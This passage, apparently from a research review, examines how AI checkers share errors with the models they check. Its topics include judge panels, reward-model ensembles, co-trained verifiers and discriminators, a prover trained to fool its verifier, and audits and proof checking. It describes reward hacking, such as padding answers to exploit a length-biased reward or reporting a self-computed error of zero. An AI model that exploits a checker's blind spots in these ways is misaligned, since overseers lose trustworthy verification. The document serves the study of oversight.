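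Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was so small because joint errors also depend on the two models' error rates, and choosing a model from another family does not lower those. In this experiment, error rates were slightly higher in cross-family pairs because two models with below-average accuracy could appear only in those pairs. Each was the only model from its family, and the table omits both.

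| Probe | Pairs | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Using a checker from a different model family reduced the share of false claims accepted by about one percentage point at most, and the reduction was no longer distinguishable from chance when the researchers compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs accepted from 0.5% to 29% of the false claims, so a designer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every family.

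### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers, which developers often don't have. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial substitute. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

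The share of claim pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is called the consistency floor, because the actual rate of shared errors cannot be lower. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the test detects six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the test cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

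Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot reveal those four errors, because when two models choose the same claim in a pair, their verdicts are the same whether that claim is true or false.

Once corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% in probes. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and the test could confirm up to 11% without labels. The test is least useful for the models that developers would most want as checkers, because a model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself. The test finds almost none of the errors such a model shares with another, however many there are.

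The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which of the claims that both models accepted were false. Of the 10% it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. However, the classifier needed labelled examples from the same dataset and did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. It also did no better with both models' activations than with one model's. An ordinary probe for truth outperformed it, and the best way to find the errors that two weak readers shared was to use a more accurate reader.

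### Three judges with less overlap

Peng and colleagues found smaller overlaps when models checked agents' work against rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared an average of 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on records of coding work. The researchers conclude that the errors came more from each model's tendencies than from the difficulty of the criteria. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict, often treating optional steps as required, while the other two were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

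The percentages look low partly because of the measure. Peng and colleagues don't define overlap, but it is usually the number of errors both models make divided by the number that at least one makes. Suppose two judges each make 100 errors and have 28 in common. At least one of them is wrong on 172 criteria, so the overlap is 16%, even though each judge makes 28% of the other's errors.

By that definition, independent judges with these error rates would have overlaps of only about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The measured overlaps correspond to correlations of a little over 0.2, close to the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found across families.

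The overlap also combines false acceptances (passing a criterion the work doesn't meet) with false rejections (failing one it does meet). A strict judge's errors are mostly false rejections and a lenient judge's are mostly false acceptances, so the two seldom make the same error. Two lenient judges could share many more false acceptances than the average suggests.

But the measure doesn't explain everything. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That corresponds to an overlap of about 40%, around twice what Peng and colleagues found. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation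 of 0.20.

The small models' results suggest that capability matters, but model generation is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, since both tested leading models of 2026. The difference in tasks is a more likely cause. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. Choosing the better of two answers leaves more room for models to share a preference that the human labellers don't have. On a set of safety comparisons, the judges from the RewardBench test matched the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. All three judges may have made some of those errors by applying a different standard from the labellers.

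Label errors could also raise the correlation between judges as accurate as those on RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used small open models, which make so many errors of their own that wrong labels should have little effect.

Judges that use a rubric can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes one version of its data in which four judges gave graded scores. All four were wrong in 17.2% to 31.5% of cases on most datasets and in 64.0% on another. Graded scores are easier to get wrong than yes-or-no verdicts, so these figures are not directly comparable with Peng and colleagues'. Researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of task to determine what causes the difference.

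### How much does a larger panel help?

When judges share errors, adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and as one vote if ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, adding more judges can't raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/ρ.

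In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

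In the main test, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two related datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer would need labelled examples to know which model was best. When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

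Some of these errors are differences of opinion, because many of the sentences are ambiguous, but ambiguity is not the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the figure for the whole set to 1.94.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two votes on similar tasks. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones could make a panel more independent and more accurate, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other.

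The effective number of votes measures how independent a panel's members are, not how often the panel is right. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it still did better than any single configuration. On the RewardBench test, Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3%.

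Repeated votes from a single judge can make the result worse. Peng and colleagues found that most judges gained little after three to five votes. On coding records, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. Extra votes hurt wherever the judge is usually wrong, as they do in voting among programs.

Panels are harder to rely on in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy towards any error that earns a reward. Designers can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a bad answer earns a high reward only if every model overrates it. Coste and colleagues tried this and related methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model to measure real quality as Gao and colleagues had done. The methods nearly eliminated overoptimisation when the researchers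 picked the best of many samples. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model ensemble in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). In one, the reward models were built on language models that had been pretrained separately, meaning that each had its own initial training on large amounts of text. In the other, the reward models shared their pretraining and differed only in their later training. Separate pretraining gave better protection against reward hacking, but neither kind of ensemble eliminated it. Some errors were common to every model in the ensemble, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when all the scores are too high.

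## Does retraining the checker alongside the worker close the gap?

Retraining the checker usually stops the worker from exploiting it, provided the new labels come from outside the pair. Unlike a fixed checker, a retrained one can learn from the outputs that training leads the worker to produce. GANs use this approach by alternating updates to the discriminator and the generator. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the critic kept learning even though the judge stayed fixed.

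Retraining the checker requires labels for the worker's new outputs. If the checker labels them itself, every flawed output it misses enters its next training set as a good example. A reward model that overrates long answers would label the worker's padded answers as good, and retraining on those labels would only strengthen its preference for length.

### How quickly does a judge go out of date?

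A judge can become less reliable even if no worker trains against it, because developers replace old models with better ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each time, the judge had to pick the right answer over a wrong one from the same model. They trained nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

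All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop doesn't prove that the judges' training was out of date, because the newer models' mistakes may just be harder to spot. Comparing judges on the same answers is more informative. On the newer models' answers, judges trained on newer answers were more accurate than judges trained on older ones, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older models' answers, the two kinds of judge were within about three points of each other.

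Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. Singh and colleagues tested 18 judges on fresh answers to questions they had trained on and on answers to unfamiliar questions. All but one did worse on the unfamiliar questions, by up to 10.2 points. A developer who retrains a judge therefore needs new questions as well as new answers.

### New comparisons in every round

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, train the policy again and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, rather than people, compared answers to 1,000 instructions per round.

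In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Reward models did best when they trained on the comparisons from every round so far, which by the end was four times as much data as in the first round. But reward models trained on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first reward model had, so fresh comparisons helped even when they didn't increase the total.

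Wolf and colleagues found that a better reward model did not repair a policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier one. The most reliable method was to discard the trained policy after each round and start again from the original. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

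The gold model defines quality in this experiment, so the results can't show what happens to errors that the labellers make too. If they mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will do so in every round, and each new reward model will learn the same mistake.

### Training a model to fool the verifier

When a problem has a known answer, a program can supply the labels. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems of this kind to train a small model, the verifier, against a larger one, the prover. The prover has two roles. In its helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Each round has four steps:

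1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong according to the answer key.
2. The verifier trains to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains on different problems, with instructions to be either helpful or sneaky.
4. The prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, go into the next verifier's training data.

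Both models return to their original parameters at the start of each round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

The prover's reward for a solution is −1 if the solution scores at or below the average for its batch. If it scores above the average, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the prover's role, and minus the difference when it doesn't. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which average 0. If the first is wrong and the second is right, their rewards are 3 and −1, and the last two get −1 each. Training therefore pushes the sneaky prover towards wrong solutions with high scores.

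To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate provers solely to fool them. Fooling verifiers from later rounds generally took more training. When the verifier had about 1% of the prover's training compute, no attack on versions from after the first round succeeded within the 8,000 steps allowed. A verifier with 0.1% remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

People also judged the helpful prover's later solutions faster and more accurately, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions eventually became almost unreadable.

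When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier of the same size together, the verifier did not become harder to fool. They say poorly chosen training settings could be the reason, but they also suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, co-training works least well for the pairs most likely to share errors.

Accurate labels don't guarantee that the verifier learns to detect errors either. In another version of the game, a solution that didn't suit the prover's role always earned the same low reward, however high its score. Later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool in this version. The researchers suggest that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what made a solution wrong.

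They also tried a version closer to iterated RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned roles and was rewarded only for the verifier's score. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, and the next verifier trained on labelled solutions from the whole run. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds. A verifier can therefore improve without a deliberately misleading opponent, as long as a source other than the two models labels the wrong solutions that fool it.

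### Fixed and co-trained checkers compared

Three other studies directly compared a fixed checker with one that kept learning during reinforcement learning. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems with a reward model that could see the correct answer. In the co-trained version, a rule picked a right answer from the policy's latest attempts. Another language model rewrote that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original higher. On a test set, the rule recognised only 63% of right answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were right.

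A discriminator needs no answer key, because each output can always be labeled by whether it came from the worker. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. They trained a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the smaller model's, and used its score as the smaller model's reward.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used GPT-5.1's answers as examples in a similar way. Their discriminator received only eight features of each answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

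| Study | Source of the labels | Fixed checker | Co-trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, Llama policy | A rule, and deliberately altered solutions | Accuracy fell from 38.5% to 24.8% | Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 42.7% |
| Chi and colleagues | Which model wrote the answer | Reward hacking after about 300 steps | No sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps |
| Wiliński and colleagues, policy first trained to copy the examples | Which model wrote the answer | Judge preferred its answers to the original model's 58.1% of the time | Judge preferred its answers 85.8% of the time |

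Co-training was far more stable in all three, but much of the protection in the mathematics experiment may have come from the rule. Training on the rule alone reached 42.2%, almost as high as training with the co-trained reward model. The reward model's examples of wrong answers were made by rewriting right ones, so retraining helped without directly labelling the policy's own exploits. A standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit, because the reward model scored about 89.7% throughout training.

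In the other two studies, the fixed discriminator rewarded length. In the study by Wiliński and colleagues, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (short pieces of text), although the examples averaged 532. By then, the discriminator scored the policy's answer above a GPT-5.1 example about 92% of the time. Regularly retraining the discriminator kept answers near 648 tokens, but removing length from the eight features worked almost as well. With length removed, the judge preferred the policy's answers 83.7% of the time with a fixed discriminator and 84.6% with one retrained alongside the policy. Retraining is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

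Co-training also needs a reasonable starting point. Chi and colleagues normally trained both models before the adversarial stage. When they skipped this step for the discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it got by copying GPT-5-Chat's answers.

### Resemblance is not correctness

A discriminator's labels are easy to produce and always accurate, but they record only which model wrote an answer. If GPT-5-Chat often makes a particular mistake, a model that repeats it looks more like GPT-5-Chat, so training doesn't teach the discriminator to penalise it. Co-training can therefore remove the worker's new habits without removing errors that also appear in the examples.

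Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore combined a discriminator with a separate test of correctness. The reward is:

reward = (1 if the output passes the test, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it)

An exploit that passes the test but has only a 5% chance of being human work, according to the discriminator, gets a reward of 0.05, while a correct solution with a 50% chance gets 0.5. In an experiment on fixing faulty programs, this reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, while the discriminator alone did not improve it. The combined reward also kept the changes small, as human programmers do.

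The researchers also tried a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed test. Training on the test alone led to reward hacking, while the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The discriminator could help because the exploits looked different from human solutions, so it would offer little protection against an exploit that looked like human work.

A co-trained discriminator's score is also a poor measure of progress. *GLARE* (2026), which alternates updates to a discriminator and a language model, warns against treating the score as a measure of quality independent of the current policy. The discriminator learns to separate good examples from the worker's current output, so the same score can mean something different later in training.

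### When the models supply their own labels

In self-rewarding training, one model is both worker and checker. It writes several answers, scores them and trains on its own preferences. Majority-vote training instead has the model answer the same question many times and rewards the most common answer. Neither method needs outside labels, so a developer can use them on questions that nobody has answered.

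These methods can improve a model whose verdicts are better than its typical answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time. A vote among enough attempts will almost always pick the right answer, and training can push its share from 40% towards 100%. If the shares are reversed, training pushes the right answer from 25% towards zero. Before training, the model's varied answers were a sign that it might be wrong, and that sign disappears as the model settles on one wrong answer.

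Majority voting can also fail completely, because a model that answered "0" to every question would always match its own majority answer and earn the full reward. Automated labels can work when people also do some of the grading, as they did for DeepSeekMath-V2.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, examined how undetected errors persist when a worker trains on a fixed checker's verdicts. A cheap model, the student, answers each question first. If a verifier rejects the answer, a stronger model, the teacher, answers instead. Two quantities matter:

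- q is the share of the student's answers that are wrong.
- β is the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is the conditional miss rate.

Their product, qβ, is the share of all questions on which the user gets a wrong answer from the student. If the student gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the verifier accepts 100 of those wrong answers, then q is 40%, β is 25% and qβ is 10%. For simplicity, we assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer and the teacher never makes a mistake.

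The student now trains on the teacher's 300 corrections. If this halves the errors that the verifier can detect and doesn't change the others, the next 1,000 answers include 150 wrong ones that the verifier rejects and 100 that it accepts. q has fallen to 25%, β has risen to 40%, and qβ is still 10%. The student's accuracy has risen from 70% to 85% according to the verifier's verdicts, but its true accuracy is only 75%, and users receive as many wrong answers as before.

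In a second version, the student also trains on its accepted answers as if they were all correct. In this example, the first round would add 700 answers, 100 of them wrong, and training would reinforce those errors. Retraining the verifier on the same labels would not help, because it would learn to accept the 100 wrong answers.

Rajput and colleagues conjecture that qβ stays constant if the student trains only on corrections and what it learns from them doesn't carry over to its undetected errors. If some of it carries over, the original qβ becomes an approximate upper limit on the final error. They tested the idea in a simulation that used simple classifiers instead of language models. The verifier accepted every answer to certain inputs.

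| Training in the simulation | Wrong answers reaching users after eight rounds | Verifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Corrections only | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Corrections and accepted answers | 29.6% | 4.5% |

The original qβ was 33.4%, so both kinds of training removed some errors that the verifier could not detect. Feeding accepted answers back left more of these errors in place, but did not make the student worse than it was at the start. Some errors were almost certain to persist in this simulation, because the verifier's blind spot is fixed and the student never receives corrections for it. The difference between the two kinds of training is more informative, though its size may not carry over to language models.

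With real language models, the researchers tested only training on corrections, and it made the students worse. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter student, between 14% and 32% of the answers reaching users were wrong, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This single run can't test the conjecture, which is about a student that improves, but it shows that a system can get much worse without any sign of it in the verifier's own figures.

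## What can reveal an error that both models share?

An error that both models miss looks the same as a right answer in the system's own records, because in both cases the worker produced an output and the checker approved it. Asking each model about a claim and its opposite exposes some shared errors, but only where a model contradicts itself. Finding the rest requires outside evidence, and no kind of outside evidence reveals every error.

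### Auditing what the checker accepted

Experts can re-mark a random sample of accepted outputs. If a share p of accepted outputs is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. If the experts find no errors in a sample of 300, the 95% upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that is wrong is therefore about 1%.

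The bound is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. If the audit finds one error in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

A checker can miss a large share of errors even when an audit bounds the error rate among accepted answers at 1%. Suppose a worker writes 10,000 answers, and the checker accepts 9,700 and rejects 300, of which 200 are wrong. After a clean audit, up to 97 of the accepted answers could still be wrong. The checker would then have missed 97 of the worker's 297 errors, or about a third. Estimating the conditional miss rate therefore requires auditing some rejected answers too. Mixing them with the accepted ones also keeps the auditors from knowing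 that the checker approved everything they see.

The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, a clean audit of 300 outputs gives a bound of 2%. They may do worse than that on persuasive text, since the readers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. Auditors who mark outputs one at a time also cannot see that a generator lacks variety. Detecting that requires a test on whole batches, such as the birthday-paradox test.

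Ruling out rare errors takes many audits. Lowering the bound on the error rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 audits that find no errors. The result also applies only to the worker and the inputs that the sample came from, so further training or a new jailbreak can make it out of date.

### Planting known errors

Developers can instead plant errors in outputs and count how many the checker catches. This requires far fewer outputs than a random audit, where most outputs are correct and so can't show whether the checker misses errors.

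Planting errors in the worker's output measures how well the checker finds planted errors, which may be easier to find than the worker's own. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the planted errors and also finds 60 of the worker's. If it catches 90% of the worker's errors too, the worker made about 67 and the checker missed about seven. If it catches only 40% of them, the result on planted errors would be the same, but the worker made 150 errors and the checker missed 90.

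Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs, but they had no natural faults to compare them with, because the agent that built the programs made no mistakes of its own in 15 runs. On two of the programs, a separate verifier caught about 15 percentage points more of the planted faults than the builder's own tests did. On the third, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so a study of that program alone would have found no benefit from a separate verifier.

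A planted error that the checker misses is more informative, because it proves that the checker can miss that kind of error. Whether this weakness matters depends on how often the worker makes the same error. An exposure audit measures how often that happens.

### Evidence the worker never saw

Sion and April propose that a separate verifier write its first tests before it sees the code and not change them afterward. They also propose that, before any code exists, a person approve a list of what the program must be shown to do, such as never letting one user read another's documents. When the program fails, the builder would receive the input that caused the failure but not the test, so it would have less opportunity to write code that merely passes.

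Their experiment left out the approved list and gave the verifier the written requirements directly. The full version of the verifier detected planted faults 220 times. In 27 of those cases, only the tests written before the verifier received the code caught the fault, and in seven, only the tests written afterward did.

Starting from the requirements also exposed gaps in them. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one program's requirements. A verifier that never saw the code asked about two of them in most runs, while the builder asked about neither. One was whether capital and small letters count as the same outside the English alphabet. No version asked whether an administrator may read every document, which only the people who want the software can decide. Tests also cannot show that the real environment differs from the one the testers imagined.

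Outside evidence is useful only if something acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs knowing that all of them had failed, so some of this evidence may have been less obvious at the time. Still, having a judge read the unused evidence, or checking the files and websites again, might have prevented many of the failures.

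### When the outside check is wrong

When a model and an outside check disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The software study by Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in the automatic checks, and the researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

The researchers solved each task by the method its instructions prescribed and found that the checks included four accuracy thresholds the method could not reach. Other checks compared the model's output with answers from a reference program. Testing such a check on the reference program proves little, because the program always agrees with its own answers. A timing error in one reference went unnoticed until three models produced identical logs that differed from it. The task's worked example showed that the models were right.

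When separate models agree on an answer that the check rejects, the check may therefore be wrong, but the models may instead share an error. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some expected answers by hand and recalculating any figure that a program reports about itself. Recalculation would have caught the fluid simulator that got full marks by reporting its own error as zero.

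Sion and April's test-running software also had a fault. It ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. The full verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly for this reason. One builder agent diagnosed the fault and refused to change its code. Without this fault, the verifier would still have blocked eight correct programs. Fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a release.

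### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Each step must apply a permitted rule to statements that the author has already proved or assumed. For example, if a proof uses the rule that the sum of two even numbers is even, the kernel requires a proof that each number is even. If either proof is missing, the kernel rejects the step, however plausible the conclusion looks.

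Lean's proof-checking kernel did not learn from examples, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's misconceptions. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, writes in *Lean* that other programs can independently check an exported proof. He also describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote a file-compression library in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, which no set of tests could do.

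Proof checking can catch errors that are easy to overlook in prose. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

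The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what the author meant. According to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so the danger is that readers will assume any Lean code covers the whole paper.

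Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a language model translating an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until Lean accepts it. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that the written argument is sound.

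Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result is about handling all possible texts, so people may still be able to check a particular statement. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. The kernel can have faults too. Xena mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof.

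### Why a simple second check is different

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why a very simple check can support a stronger guarantee than a complex one. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. Channel A has about 100,000 lines of software, so it almost certainly contains faults. Channel B is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults at all.

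When both channels are complex, the chance that both fail depends on the covariance of their difficulty functions, which is very hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using a different probability for B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail. The argument has four steps:

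1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this occasion, so the probabilities multiply.

This gives:

probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

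If A fails once in 1,000 times and there is a 1% chance that B has any fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 times.

The argument assumes that the engineers know both probabilities and have correctly defined what counts as a failure. In practice, they have to estimate the probabilities, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such common causes. With C at 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to 2 in 100,000, and improving either channel cannot bring it below C.

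An Airbus A340 had a common-cause failure of this kind in 2005. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A faulty control computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore it unless both control computers had failed.

Uncertainty about the estimates can also make the guaranteed bound on the chance of failure much higher than their product. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, consider an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. If the assessor doesn't know how the two doubts are related, or how high the probabilities could be if those limits are wrong, the guaranteed upper bound is about 5%.

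The product argument doesn't help when the checker is a learned model. Such a checker is certain to make some errors, so p_B, the probability that channel B makes any errors at all, is 1, and the bound equals the worker's error rate. A proof checker is a better candidate for channel B, provided that the formal statement is right.

However, training the worker against channel B can invalidate the fourth step, because the worker may learn to exploit any fault in B. Suppose B has a 1% chance of having a fault, and the worker is wrong 1% of the time if B is perfect but 50% of the time if B is faulty. The probability that a wrong answer gets through is then up to 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying 1% by 1%. Littlewood and Rushby wrote about engineered systems, in which neither channel learns from the other.

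### Costs, and tasks without outside evidence

Formal proofs used to take specialists years, but models have made them much faster to produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Human audits can't be sped up this way. Reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study spent 50 minutes on each program, and at that rate auditing 300 programs would take 250 hours.

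| Evidence | Example of the cost | Shared errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of accepted outputs | 250 hours for 300 programs | Rare errors, and errors that the auditors also miss |
| Planted errors | Someone has to write realistic errors, but can reuse them | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Separately written tests | 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per small program in Sion and April's study | Mistakes in the requirements, and cases that nobody tests |
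| Proof checker | 17 hours of model time for the Navier–Stokes proof | A formal statement that does not say what the author meant |

For some tasks, an answer can be checked only against what the user meant. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives the example of a user who asks how many accounts were connected to another "during March". The phrase could refer to when the connections existed or to when the database recorded them. A program can check the count for either reading, but it can't determine from the database which one the user wanted. Zhang recommends asking the user when the readings give different answers.

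Other tasks have no timely evidence. A ten-year forecast can be checked only after ten years, when the model that made it will be long out of use. Judgements of taste can be compared with what people prefer, but there may be no further fact to test those preferences against. No audit, test or proof can show how an individual patient would have responded to a treatment they did not receive.
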